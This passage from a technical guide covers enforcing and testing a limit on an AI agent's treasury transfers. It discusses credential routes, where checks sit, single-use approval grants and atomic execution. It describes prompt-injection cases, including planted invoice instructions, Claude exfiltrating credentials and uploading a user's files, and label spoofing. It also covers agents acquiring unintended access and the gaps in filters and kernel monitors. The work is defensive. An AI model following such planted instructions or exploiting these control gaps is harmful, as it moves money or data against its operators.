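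A shell is harder to fit into such a graph because nobody can list every program that an agent might write. Zhu and Wang advise operators to replace the shell with a fixed set of typed operations or exclude it from the guarantee. The treasury company can't exclude it, because its claim covers every program that could move the money. The company can still make the problem manageable by identifying what such a program would need, which is a credential that the payment service accepts. If programs run in the shell can't get such a credential, it matters much less what the agent writes.

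### Agents that acquire new access

An inventory of an agent's access can be out of date within hours, because the agent may since have opened an account, rented a server or received a new key. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines this case. Suppose a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The price, order and delivery receipt all pass their checks, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which nobody meant to give the agent.

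Spending limits don't solve this. In another example, four workers enrol at no cost under four different aliases, although the task permits only one. In a third, the agent gets a refund but keeps the credential that came with the purchase.

Zhu and Wang propose a broker that treats the delivery of a resource and permission to use it as separate events. After the agent proposes a purchase, the broker reserves the budget, dispatches the order and quarantines whatever comes back. It works out from the provider's authenticated records what the resource can do, and only then decides whether to activate it. The agent never sees the raw credential. It gets a reference that works only through the broker, which checks each later use. Some cloud providers already make part of this distinction. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach a particular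 set of access rights to it.

In tests on simulated acquisitions, the reference design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang constructed these cases themselves and assume complete mediation, meaning that every acquisition, returned resource and later use goes through the broker. That assumption fails if an agent can register for a service from an ordinary browser.

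The treasury company's inventory therefore has to include every power to create a credential. Suppose the payment service emails a reset link to the mailbox where invoices arrive, and anyone who opens the link can issue a new key to treasury-01. The agent reads that mailbox. It holds no key on the day of the inventory, but an invoice with planted instructions could lead it to request a reset, open the link and obtain one.

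### The treasury paths

The table applies the method to one action, a transfer of 10,000 USDC from treasury-01 to a stranger who is not initially on the approved list. The company and the routes are illustrative. The second column lists the parties who would have to misuse their access or fall under an attacker's control. It leaves out the payment service and the gateway when a route only needs them to work as designed, which is stricter than Wu and colleagues' count.

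| Route | Who can use it | Mark | Change before 1 November | Who can use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, after two finance employees add the stranger to the list | Two finance employees together | Mediated | None | Two finance employees together |
| Gateway, after IT resets both employees' passwords and signs as each of them | IT | Open | Give the employees signing keys that IT cannot reset | Nobody |
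| Month-end script, run from the agent's shell | The agent's server | Open | Revoke the script's key | Nobody |
| Payment service's website, through a session left open in the agent's browser | The agent's server | Open | End the session and remove that login's right to make transfers | Nobody |
| New key, from a reset link in the invoice mailbox | The agent's server | Open | Have the payment service require approval from the finance director and the head of security | Those two together |
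| Nightly fee job, with a changed recipient | IT | Open | Revoke the job's key and pay fees from another account | Nobody |
| Altered gateway release, or a copy of the gateway's key | The security team | Open | Keep the key in hardware that runs only releases signed by both security and IT | Security and IT together |
| Allowance granted to a former contractor | Nobody: the company revoked it, and a test withdrawal failed | Denied | None | Nobody |

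Before the changes, the routes give four sets of parties: {finance employee 1, finance employee 2}, {IT}, {the agent's server} and {the security team}. None contains another, so all four are minimal, and the smallest have one member. The claim's threat model excludes IT and the security team but includes the agent's server. One invoice with planted instructions could be enough to move the money, so the claim is false.

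After the changes, the minimal coalitions are {finance employee 1, finance employee 2}, {finance director, head of security} and {security team, IT}, so the smallest has two members. The strongest attacker in the threat model has the agent's server and one finance employee. That pair contains none of the three coalitions, so the claim holds against every route in the table. The company should still add the last route to its written exclusions, because the claim assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's machine, and a reader may not realise that this also means trusting the people who maintain it.

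The second row is marked open although the transfer goes through a gateway that works correctly. The list has two valid signatures, but one administrator made both.

### Routes that nobody has found

No search can show that there isn't a ninth route. Zhu and Wang point out that whether someone can acquire a given right is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible system. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their method finds hidden powers. Li and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on the map they audited and exclude undeclared channels. If a claim of protection required certainty about unknown routes, nobody could make one.

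The company can still close some routes without finding them. If it revokes every credential for treasury-01 and issues a single new one to the gateway, a forgotten key on an old laptop stops working. Some legitimate jobs will probably break too, and their owners' complaints will reveal routes that the search missed. The payment service can also list the keys, sessions and allowances that are still active. Checking that list is much quicker than searching every file the company owns, but it relies on the claim's assumption that the service accepts only valid credentials.

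Comparing the payment service's statement with the gateway's log, as the decision rule requires, also helps find routes, because an unmatched transfer reveals one that was missed. But this comparison can't find a route that nobody has used, and a scan of the company's software can miss a route that appears only when the system runs. Zhu and Wang therefore recommend evidence from both ends of the path.

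The company can also test the search. Before it begins, someone outside the search team could hide a harmless but working credential, limited to a tiny amount, in a place where a careless employee might have left one. If the team doesn't find it, the assessor has good reason to doubt that the team would have found one left by accident.

When a new route is found, Zhu and Wang require a new version of the inventory and don't extend the old proof to cover it. The treasury claim is stricter about the past. If the company learns in December that the agent could have read another working key in November, the November claim was false, no matter how carefully the company had searched.

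## Choose where the check sits

The treasury company could refuse an improper transfer inside the agent's software, on the way to the payment service, or at the account itself. The location determines how much information the check has about a request and which callers it can stop. A check inside the agent's software can use the fact that the user asked the agent to pay the hosting bill, but it can't stop the month-end script. A check at the account can stop both the agent and the script, but it has little information about the reason for a transfer.

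### Four locations around the agent

Errico describes four architectures for checking an agent's actions. In one, the protocol gateway, the agent connects to a proxy instead of directly to its tools. The proxy receives each tool call with its parameters in named fields and forwards the call if the policy permits it. A gateway is easy to install because the operator mainly has to change the address the agent connects to. But it receives nothing when the agent opens a web connection itself, queries a database directly or runs a shell command. It also doesn't receive the user's original request unless the agent's software passes it on. Anyone relying on a gateway has to trust the people who configure the network as well as the gateway's code. A gateway suits effects, such as customer refunds, that the agent can cause only through tools behind it.

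The operator can instead build the check into the agent's software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to build the agent, so that every tool function runs the check first. This check has the most information: the user's request, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and sometimes its reasoning. It suits decisions that depend on the task, such as whether an email to an outsider fits what the user asked for. However, it runs inside the program it supervises. Code that calls a tool directly skips the check, and so does a tool that a developer adds later and forgets to connect to it. Anyone relying on the check has to trust the developers and every library the agent loads.

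*Stop Means Stop* (2026), which introduces a gate of this kind, offers two ways to reduce that trust. The first is a scanner that searches the source code for direct calls to functions with registered effects. It can't follow calls that the program chooses while running, so the paper claims only that the scanner makes accidental bypass harder. The second, stronger way is to run the tools in a restricted network where the gate is the only address they can reach. If someone forgets to connect a payment tool to the gate, the payment then fails instead of going through unchecked.

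Kernel-level monitoring moves the check into the core of the operating system. Programs must make system calls to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, eBPF lets an operator attach small programs to these calls. The check applies to every supervised process, whatever library or language it uses, so an agent can avoid it only by exploiting a flaw in the kernel or using a computer the monitor doesn't cover. This approach requires trusting the kernel and the machine's administrators.

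A kernel monitor can infer little about an action's meaning from system calls. A payment of 50 USDC to the hosting company and one of 10,000 to a stranger both reach the kernel as encrypted data for the same address. Errico therefore doesn't accept a kernel monitor alone as conforming to AARM. A kernel monitor suits effects that the kernel can recognise, such as reading a named file or connecting to a forbidden address.

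A check in the kernel can also have gaps. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design for checking tool calls there, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated". The check covered tool calls and the functions offered to sandboxed programs, but six other system-call paths still had no check.

The remaining architecture, vendor integration, is for agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers. The vendor's software sends each tool call to the customer's policy service and waits for a decision before running it. The vendor decides how much context to send, and the customer has to trust that no tool bypasses this check. This suits actions inside the vendor's product, such as sharing a document from a hosted workspace. If the vendor offers no such hook, Errico suggests enforcing the policy at the tools and interfaces that the customer controls. The treasury company should do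 that even if the vendor offers one, because its claim includes transfers that no agent starts.

An operator can combine checks at different locations. In the system tested in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a guard examines each proposed call, and tools run in a container that can be set up without its own network route. When the guard approves a web request, a program outside the container sends it. The guard interprets the request, and the missing route prevents the tool from sending it without approval, but the guard's policy still has to check the right fields.

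### A kernel monitor and its cost

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux monitor that limits what a task can do with listed files and directories. A model may suggest a rule for each one, but a person makes the final choice between "allow", "deny" and "no_egress". The launcher then creates the agent's process and holds it until the rules are installed. If installation fails, the process never runs.

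"Deny" blocks attempts to open, create, truncate, delete or rename the file. "No_egress" lets a process read the file but cuts off its network access from then on. Child processes inherit the restriction, and other processes acquire it when they read from a file or pipe that a restricted process has written to. The monitor checks network use whenever a program creates a socket, connects or sends data. Checking only the connection would miss a program that connects first, reads the secret and then sends it.

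The treasury company could apply "no_egress" to the configuration file that holds the month-end script's key. The script could still read the key, but after that it couldn't contact the payment service. That supports a claim about this file and this task's processes, but not the treasury claim, because the same key would still work from a laptop. Cui and colleagues also exclude unlisted files, some channels between processes and a compromised kernel. The restriction can't be lifted during a task, so a harmless read of the file may block legitimate work.

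The researchers measured the monitor's overhead on Linux 6.15 with three workloads that repeatedly accessed files. They ran each configuration five times to warm up and 30 times for measurement, then compared the results with runs without the monitor.

| Test machine | Median slowdown across the three workloads |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine with eight virtual processors | 11.96–12.89% |
| Physical AMD machine with 32 logical processors | 35.79–61.54% |

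The percentages were higher on the physical machine because it did the underlying work much faster, not because the monitor took longer. In one workload, the monitor added about 1.8 seconds to 14.9 in the virtual machine, and about 0.5 seconds to 0.8 on the physical one.

A separate test on Linux 7.0 gives a better idea of the time added per operation. A million cycles of opening, reading and closing a file took 0.76 seconds without the monitor and 1.02 seconds with it, or about a quarter of a microsecond more per cycle. The timings exclude model calls and human decisions, so an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model would probably slow down by a much smaller percentage. Loading the monitor also made file access 8 to 14 per cent slower for unsupervised programs on the same machine.

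### Confine the agent or guard the resource

ContractWarden confines a task. The alternative is to guard the thing that the task might harm, and the two approaches support different claims.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, run the agent inside an "Airlock", a sandbox that connects to the outside world only through an agreed list of tools. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call follows the agreed rules, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. In one example, a planted email leads an AI travel agent to try to send a client's passport to a stranger. The rules allow only the consulate to receive the passport, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock doesn't run the call.

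The proof is about a model of each tool, so its value depends on how well the model matches reality. *Coverage* is the assumption that the model allows for everything the tool can really do. For every input i and starting state s that the model admits:

E(i, s, s′) ⇒ D(i, s, s′)

E(i, s, s′) means that the real system can reach state s′ at some point during the call, and D(i, s, s′) means that the model allows for it. Suppose the payment service sometimes repeats a transfer after a lost connection, but the model allows for only one payment. Coverage then fails, and the account can go over budget even though the proof is correct.

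*Fidelity* is the assumption that the system's records continue to describe the world. Let ρ(w, s) mean that the recorded state s is a valid description of the world w, and let Ê track the real changes in both. For every call that the model admits:

ρ(w, s) and Ê(i, w, s, w′, s′) ⇒ ρ(w′, s′)

If the record is valid when a call starts, it must stay valid throughout the call. The treasury gateway would violate this if its record showed only 20,000 USDC sent today when the nightly job had sent another 15,000 by its own route. The daily limit of 30,000 would already be exceeded, but the gateway would still allow another 10,000.

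An agent that could act outside the Airlock might break either assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore also assume isolation, which means that the agent affects the system only through the calls the Airlock runs. They prove that, under this assumption, any effect a tool can have with the agent present is also possible without the agent, so an engineer who has established coverage and fidelity for the tools doesn't have to repeat the work for each new agent. If the proof checker, the Airlock and the rules are also sound, the protection holds at every moment, even against a hostile agent.

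Isolation restricts only the agent. To protect against services and other parties, Ciliberto and colleagues use *custody*, which applies complete mediation to the resource instead of the agent. If the treasury company only confines its agent, the nightly job and an employee on the payment service's website can still move money. If the gateway holds the only working credential for treasury-01, all of them have to go through it, including any caller nobody knew about. Custody also helps with fidelity, because the gateway makes every transfer from the account and so its daily total can't miss one.

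The treasury claim therefore needs custody of the account. Confinement remains useful for effects that have no single resource to guard. Customer data, for example, can leave through many mail servers and websites, most of which belong to other people. The company can keep some data away from the agent altogether. The Airlock does this with the passport, which a tool sends without showing the agent its contents. When the agent has to read the data, the company must confine every process that receives a copy.

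Confinement doesn't have to be total either. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent may keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the rules. For example, the claim about transfers would still allow the treasury agent to hold a key that can only read the account statement.

### Before the action or after it

A check in the right place may still run too late. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a control system from Wang's own company that connects to many kinds of agent software. Some of that software lets the system stop an action, while some only reports what has already happened. Wang argues that an operator should disclose which kind is in use, including whether the check runs before the action and whether an approval can pause the action. Wang also wants operators to disclose whether the records are complete and preserve session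 and tool identities.

Wang sorts approvals into four classes. The last column applies them to the treasury.

| Class | What happens | What the company can claim about this route |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The control system, or a component attached to it, can pause the action before any effect | An unapproved transfer cannot occur, if the gate works |
| Delegated runtime control | Another component enforces the decision, and Wang's system keeps the record | The same, given evidence about the other component |
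| Runtime-controlled | The action runs without a firm review beforehand | The transfer ran, whether or not anyone approved it |
| Observe-only | The record arrives after the action or after the agent has stopped | The recorded transfers occurred |

Suppose the transfer tool shows the finance director an approval window but sends the money if she doesn't answer within a minute. The log may be full of genuine approvals, even though the transfers would have gone through without them. The company can detect this by leaving a test request unanswered and checking whether money leaves the account.

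Operators often run a new control in "shadow" mode, where it records what it would have decided but lets every action proceed. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends this for finding missing connections and misidentified actions, but warns that it can't show that the control prevents an effect. Moving to enforcement also takes more than changing a setting, because retries and background jobs may have routes that the shadow control never had to block.

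Wang and Errico rank interception through an SDK and through a gateway in opposite orders because they rate different things. Wang rates how closely the control system can take part in an action, and scores the SDK as strong and the gateway as moderate. Errico rates how hard the control system is to bypass, and scores the SDK as medium and the gateway as high. Errico's scale matters more for a claim that an effect cannot occur.

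### Instructions and filters

The easiest place to put a rule is the agent's prompt: "Never pay anyone who is not on the approved list." But if the model follows a planted invoice instead, the instruction does nothing to stop the tool call. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal for Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, Silverlock says that a boundary is not a boundary if you can talk your way past it.

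Under the treasury claim's threat model, the agent can attempt anything its tools and files allow, so the claim has to hold even after a bad attempt has begun. A prompt can make such an attempt less likely, but that adds no support to the claim.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told it to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect.

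A probabilistic filter, such as a second model that reviews each action, can support a claim about rates. Anthropic reports that the filter in one mode of its coding product catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions before they run. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of ten such actions would get past the filter would be about 84 per cent. Attackers can also learn from their failures. In a prompt injection test, the success rate against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, rose from about 0.1 per cent on a single attempt to 5 or 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts.

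A claim about a filter, like evidence about a classifier, should name the version tested, the set of attacks, and the number of attempts.

Moving a filter to a location that is harder to bypass doesn't guarantee that its decisions are correct. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), the kernel holds system calls until another program has handled them, and a language model decides whether to allow them. The agent can't easily skip this step, but the model can still make the wrong decision. For some network connections, it must decide using only the destination and port number.

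### Boundaries outside the model

OpenAI, Cloudflare and Anthropic all recommend firm limits outside the model, but they emphasise different places to put them. Each has a commercial interest in the subject, and Anthropic and Cloudflare are largely describing their own designs.

OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to an action's effect. A payment system, for example, should enforce spending thresholds itself. Under this advice, the model and the software that directs it guide planning and send requests for help, while the affected resource enforces the limits. This suits the treasury well, but it leaves much of the work to the customer, who runs or configures those resources.

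Cloudflare's proposal puts one check in the harness and another on the network path. The harness can distinguish reading a record from changing it, whereas usually only the destination is visible on the network. The proposal also narrows the agent's permissions during a task. In Silverlock's example, the system blocks a finance agent's route to an outside support desk before giving the agent a protected report. If the agent then follows a planted instruction to send the account history to that desk, both checks block the request. The guarantee holds only if traffic cannot bypass the checks and the system that coordinates them refuses requests when it fails. The proposal is a reference architecture, so it is better evidence of a coherent design than of a working deployment.

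Anthropic concentrates on the environment around the agent. Its Cowork product, which works on files on a user's computer, runs code in a virtual machine with access to selected folders and approved internet addresses. Anthropic learned from an outside report how an attack could get past these limits. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. The company has since added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

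Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function there. The treasury company would make the same mistake if it let the agent's server contact only the payment service. That rule would stop the agent from sending data to a stranger's website, but not from sending a stranger money with any key it found. Since the gateway makes the payments, the company can remove the payment service from the agent's list of approved addresses.

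## Bind each approval to the exact action

A gateway that receives every transfer still has to check that each one is the transfer somebody approved. If the finance director approves the agent's plan to pay the hosting bill, she has approved a purpose, and the agent will choose the recipient's address later. If she approves use of the transfer tool, she has approved any transfer the tool can make.

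### How an approval stops matching the action

Even an approval that covered every detail can stop matching the action. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents that manage computer infrastructure, describes an agent with permission to take a test server out of service. The agent presents that permission but names a production database server as the target. In another case, two tasks present the same permission at the same moment, and separate checks accept both because they share no record of its use. If the connection drops after the agent sends a request but before it receives a response, the agent can't tell whether the action took effect, and trying again may repeat it.

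A change in circumstances can invalidate an approval even when the action stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves the payment of invoice 4711, and the company then blocks the vendor. The amount and recipient are the same, but the approval should no longer count. The same applies if the approval expires or a stricter policy replaces the one in force when the approver signed.

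Wu and colleagues call this the execution-release problem. They ask what must be true before one AI-generated action, with every detail fixed, may receive the authority to execute. Their answer is EBL-Core, which they illustrate with a transfer of 7,500 USDC from the account treasury-01.

### From a request to a grant

EBL-Core starts from the intent, a structured record of what someone authorised. In the example, the intent allows a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC to one recipient, beneficiary-alice, on the main network and within a window of 1,000 seconds. Another component has to turn the original request into this record. If that component picks the wrong Alice, EBL-Core cannot detect the error.

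The agent's software then fixes everything the intent left open. The result is the candidate action x: send 7,500 USDC to beneficiary-alice, with a fee of at most 25 units. A plan doesn't qualify as a candidate, and neither does a request whose recipient the agent will choose later. The software computes a fingerprint of the candidate:

id(x) = Commit(Canon(x))

Canon rewrites the action in a standard form, so the order of the fields makes no difference. Commit produces the fingerprint. The test implementation uses SHA-256, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output. Any change to the amount or recipient therefore produces a different fingerprint.

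The root policy (version 3) and the operational policy (version 17) must both permit the candidate. At 7,500 USDC it is within their limits of 10,000 and 9,000, and the root policy also requires the main network and an enabled, funded account. If Allow(K, P) is the set of candidates that pass under root policy K and operational policy P, and ∅ is an empty operational policy, then:

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

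Administrators who edit only the operational policy can therefore forbid more transfers, but they can't permit one that the root policy forbids. This limit doesn't apply to someone who can replace the root policy.

The policies also impose evidence obligations, which are facts that the system must establish before it allows the transfer. The root policy requires evidence that the recipient is on the approved list and that the balance is sufficient. The operational policy adds approval by a quorum. Each obligation has the status VALID, UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT, and only VALID counts in favour of the transfer. If the system can't reach the approval records, it must deny the request. VALID evidence satisfies the rules about its source, form and freshness, but it can still be false or mistaken. For example, an approver who was deceived by a forged invoice can still give a VALID approval.

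In the example, all three obligations are VALID 100 seconds into the window and both policies permit the transfer, so the decision is ALLOW. The deciding component may use only its recorded inputs, with no hidden clock or live lookup, so another program can repeat the calculation and should reach the same decision for the same reason.

A release contract records this decision, the fingerprints of its inputs, the policy versions and a validity period. The contract does not authorize moving money. A separate step issues the grant, which can be used only once and only for this transfer. The grant starts as ISSUED, ends as CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED, and can never return to ISSUED.

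### The redemption condition

Using a grant is called redemption. At that point, the gateway compares the original inputs B, and the recorded derivation π of the decision, with the current inputs R. For a grant g and its release contract erc, RedeemOK(g, erc, B, π, R) is true if and only if all eight of these conditions hold:

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| VerifyERC(erc, B, π) = VALID | The contract matches the original inputs, and the derivation supports its decision. |
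| erc.decision = ALLOW | The decision was to allow the action. |
| state(g) = ISSUED | Nobody has used or revoked the grant, and it has not expired. |
| GrantBoundTo(g, erc) | The grant belongs to this contract. |
| id(xᵣ) = erc.candidateId | The action now requested has the same fingerprint as the action in the contract. |
| Scope(g) ⊆ erc.authorityScope | The grant gives no more authority than the contract allows. |
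| tᵣ ∈ erc.interval | The current time is within the validity period. |
| CurrentConditionsHold(erc, B, R) | The policy versions, evidence and context are the same as before. The action still fits the intent, both policies still permit it, and every obligation is still VALID. |

Wu and colleagues make three changes to the transfer. Changing the recipient to beneficiary-bob changes the fingerprint, so the gateway would refuse the transfer even if Bob were on the approved list. If the approval expires before redemption, its obligation is no longer VALID, and the gateway refuses even though the amount and recipient are correct. Finally, if 32 requests try to redeem the grant simultaneously, at most one can change it from ISSUED to CONSUMED. The others fail because the grant is already CONSUMED.

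Read literally, the condition in the last row of the table means that any other transaction on the account would invalidate the grant. The context in the example includes a balance of 10,000 and a ledger version label, ledger-state-42, and another transaction would give the ledger a new version. The system would then have to decide again using fresh data, although it could reuse the approvals if they were still valid. This could happen often on a busy account.

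### Why the check and the effect must be one step

Checking all eight conditions is not enough if something can change before the money moves. Two requests could both find the grant ISSUED before either marked it as used. The balance could also fall, or the approval could expire, between the check and the transfer. EBL-Core therefore requires a single transition:

⟨ISSUED, s⟩ → ⟨CONSUMED, Δ(s, x)⟩

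Here s is the state of the account before the transfer and Δ(s, x) is its state afterwards. The check, the use of the grant and the transfer happen as a single step, so no other event can come between them.

In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) gives a general argument for this requirement by proving that a system with separate decision and execution steps can't guarantee that every action is permissible when it runs. For example, a policy engine might check an account's balance and allow a transfer, but another agent's transaction could reduce the balance before the transfer runs. A more detailed policy would not help, because the decision was correct when the engine made it. The proof assumes that outside events can change the relevant state between the two steps and that the system can neither prevent nor predict them. With a lock or a database transaction, that assumption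 no longer holds, so the remedy is to add one of these rather than refine the policy.

Human approval has the same problem. If the finance director approves a transfer an hour after the system referred it to her, the transfer runs against the account as it is then, so Fernandez requires a new check at that point. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete tool call when it asks for approval and later resumes from the saved copy. That stops the agent from changing the recipient while it waits, but the company may have blocked the vendor in the meantime, and the saved call doesn't include that change.

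Agents also create such gaps when they check something with one tool and act on it with another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes replacing each risky pair of calls with a single tool, rewriting prompts and adding monitoring. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, these measures together reduced the share of executed runs with the flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on 66 tasks. That reduction is useful, but the flaw still occurred two-thirds as often as before, so the treasury company shouldn't rely on the agent to make its calls in a safe order.

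A single step is difficult for the company's gateway because the grant is in its own database and the money is in the payment service's. He and Yu distinguish three levels of protection for an action on an outside system. At level A, the outside system checks a stated condition and makes the change in one step. At level B, the gateway checks again just before sending the request, which leaves a short gap between the check and the change. At level C, the gateway can only observe the effect after the outside system has accepted the request. Unless the payment service can make a transfer conditional on the balance or another stated fact, the company should claim no more than level B for that fact.

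The company can still prevent repeated use without the payment service's help. KedgeFlow's gateway marks the permission as used before it contacts the target, and never restores it just because no response arrives. In one test, a simulated target made the requested change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second request, even though it had a new identifier. For a payment, this rule avoids paying twice but may leave an invoice unpaid until somebody checks the account statement. The company also needs evidence that the original transfer isn't just delayed before it issues another permission.

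### The tests of EBL-Core

Wu and colleagues tested their reference implementation on this kind of transfer only.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 static vectors | Fixed inputs, including malformed requests, forbidden transfers and faulty evidence | All 34 produced the expected decision and reason, and a separate verifier reproduced them |
| 15 lifecycle checks | Altered contracts, changed actions or policies, and expired, revoked or used grants | All 15 had the expected outcome |
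| 100 trials of concurrent redemption | 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, or 3,200 attempts in all | Exactly one redemption and one test effect in every trial |
| 100 revocation races | One request to revoke a grant and one to redeem it at the same time | One valid final state in every race, and no effect after a revocation |

These results show that software can carry out the rules and that the rules are precise enough to test. During development, the tests uncovered an ambiguity. One program treated a request with an empty target as malformed, while the other treated it as well-formed but inconsistent with the intent. Wu and colleagues then made both programs follow the specification.

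The race results provide less support for a claim about real payments because the grants and the test effect were in one Python program, where a single lock could cover both the check and the effect. A real payment service doesn't share a lock with its customers' gateways. The verifier also uses the same code as the deciding component to standardise and fingerprint the inputs, so both could miss an error in that code.

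Wu and colleagues say they do not claim that the programs are independent, that the implementation is ready for production, or that the tests formally prove correctness. The tests also do not show that the deployment conditions listed earlier hold, such as there being no other route to the payment. Wu and colleagues have a commercial interest in such controls, so an independently written implementation that passed the same tests would be stronger evidence.

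### When the exact action is the wrong one

Exact binding can't repair a policy that permits the wrong action. He and Yu showed this with a deliberately permissive policy. An undesirable request to take a server out of service received a valid permission, passed every check and took effect.

He and Yu's other tests, like those of EBL-Core, mainly check that a permission is used correctly. In 6,560 concurrent attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions, exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. In a separate test, 32 concurrent calls to the gateway produced one effect on the simulated target. They made only three attempts to reach that target without going through the gateway, and the target refused all three because the callers lacked the right credential or certificate. But the test program knew the credential, so these attempts don't rule out that an agent on the same machine could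 have found it. They ran everything on one workstation and don't claim to have covered every route in a real deployment.

Making approvals single-use also doesn't prevent two of them from causing harm together. In one of their examples, a service has three servers and needs two to stay up. Two agents each receive approval to take down a different server. Either approval is reasonable alone, but using both leaves only one server running. The treasury company would have the same problem with its daily limit of 30,000 USDC. If it had already sent 15,000 that day, either of two 10,000 transfers would be within the limit, but both would bring the total to 35,000. The gateway therefore has to update the daily total in the same step in which it accepts a transfer.

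Duplicate invoices can defeat single use in a similar way. KedgeFlow doesn't automatically detect when two grants cover the same piece of business. If a supplier sends one invoice by email and again through a website, the agent could obtain a grant for each copy and pay twice. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that accepts each invoice number from a given supplier only once.

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) examines a different failure, in which the policy engine never receives one of the policies it needs. Suppose the company's legal department maintains a sanctions policy, but the gateway loads only the treasury policy. The engine may correctly answer ALLOW under the treasury policy even though the sanctions policy forbids the transfer. The paper proposes "binding-complete execution admission", in which the system must first get the list of required policies from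 an independently accepted source, rather than infer it from the policies already loaded. It must then verify that the decision used the right version of each policy and concerned the exact action being considered. For instance, approvals to remove member B from a group can't be used to remove member C.

They tested parts of this proposal with two policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, in 72 scenarios, which gave 144 records. In 111 records the engine ran and the outcome was as expected, and in another 24 the system stopped the request before it reached the engine, also as expected. The remaining nine involved unsupported features, properties the researchers did not claim, or a limitation they had already acknowledged. The system admitted the action in only six of the 111 records, so the tests provide much more evidence about refusals than about legitimate requests.

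A later review found a defect that these scenarios did not cover. The system could admit an otherwise valid payment request after someone deleted the field that names the target member. The reference implementation, meant as a check, had the same defect. Wang and colleagues disclosed the defect but left it unrepaired in the archived version. They also state that their method can't discover a required policy missing from the accepted list, or correct a policy engine that wrongly returns ALLOW. The same four Havenlon employees wrote both this paper and EBL-Core, so the two papers are not independent support for the approach.

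A misleading screen can also lead a person to approve the wrong action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) includes a test called label spoofing, in which an argument has a trustworthy name such as "Target" but the real target is different. The finance director might see "Target: beneficiary-alice" and approve a transfer to Bob. The gateway would then execute exactly what she had signed. To prevent this, the gateway should generate the approval screen from the candidate it will later fingerprint, without using the agent's description.

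### Approve each action or a batch

EBL-Core's basic version covers one action per grant and leaves grants for several actions to a future extension. However, approving every transfer separately takes time, and strict matching can block legitimate transfers. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, a strict rule rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the expected tool as different from the proposed action, including 66 after approval. A human audit found that differences in how the agents wrote the same action were a major source of false rejections. A company can avoid many of them by saving the approved call and executing that copy instead of having the agent write it again.

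It can be useful to make the rule for when an agent must ask broader than the approval itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires approval for any action that can send information outside the organisation, so an agent can't avoid asking by putting meeting details in a calendar invitation instead of an email. The approval should still name the recipient and the content. Otherwise, an agent could use approval for one harmless email to send out a customer database.

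Suppose the treasury company has 12 invoices to pay today, totaling 24,000 USDC. It could show the approvers a fixed list of all 12 recipients and amounts and ask them to sign it once. The system can then check each transfer against the list and issue a single-use grant for it. Since each payment changes the ledger, the system may have to issue the grants one at a time, but it doesn't have to ask the approvers again. An attacker who takes control of the agent after the approvers sign can delay or reorder payments, but can't change an amount or a recipient.

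The other option is a bounded approval, such as "up to 24,000 USDC today, to any supplier on the approved list". This is more convenient because the approvers don't need to know the invoices in advance. However, an attacker who controls the agent could send the whole amount to one dishonest supplier in three transfers, each within the limit of 10,000. The gateway also has to track the remaining amount and reduce it in the same indivisible step as each transfer. Otherwise, two simultaneous payments could both spend the last 10,000.

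For most supplier payments, the fixed list is the better choice because it needs only one signing session and keeps the exact binding. Its main weakness is that an approver may skim 12 rows and miss a forged invoice. Separate prompts draw attention to each payment, but people may start approving them by habit. Neither EBL-Core's tests nor KedgeFlow's involved human approvers, so they don't show which arrangement catches more forgeries. The company can reasonably insist on separate approval for payments to new recipients, where a mistake is most likely to send money to a stranger. A bounded approval makes sense for small, frequent payments if the company can afford to lose the whole amount.

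The choice also affects what the company may claim. Treasury policy version 3 limits amounts and recipients but doesn't require anyone to approve individual transfers, so a bounded approval is compatible with the treasury claim. The company could truthfully say "someone approves every payment" if it used separate approvals or a fixed list, but with a bounded approval it could claim only that someone approved the limits.

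## Test the claim, including the refusals

The treasury company has closed the routes it found and tied each grant to one transfer, but most of its evidence so far is about how the system should behave. Before 1 November it has to test the gateway it actually runs, and most of the tests should attempt payments that must not go through.

### Judge each test by the account

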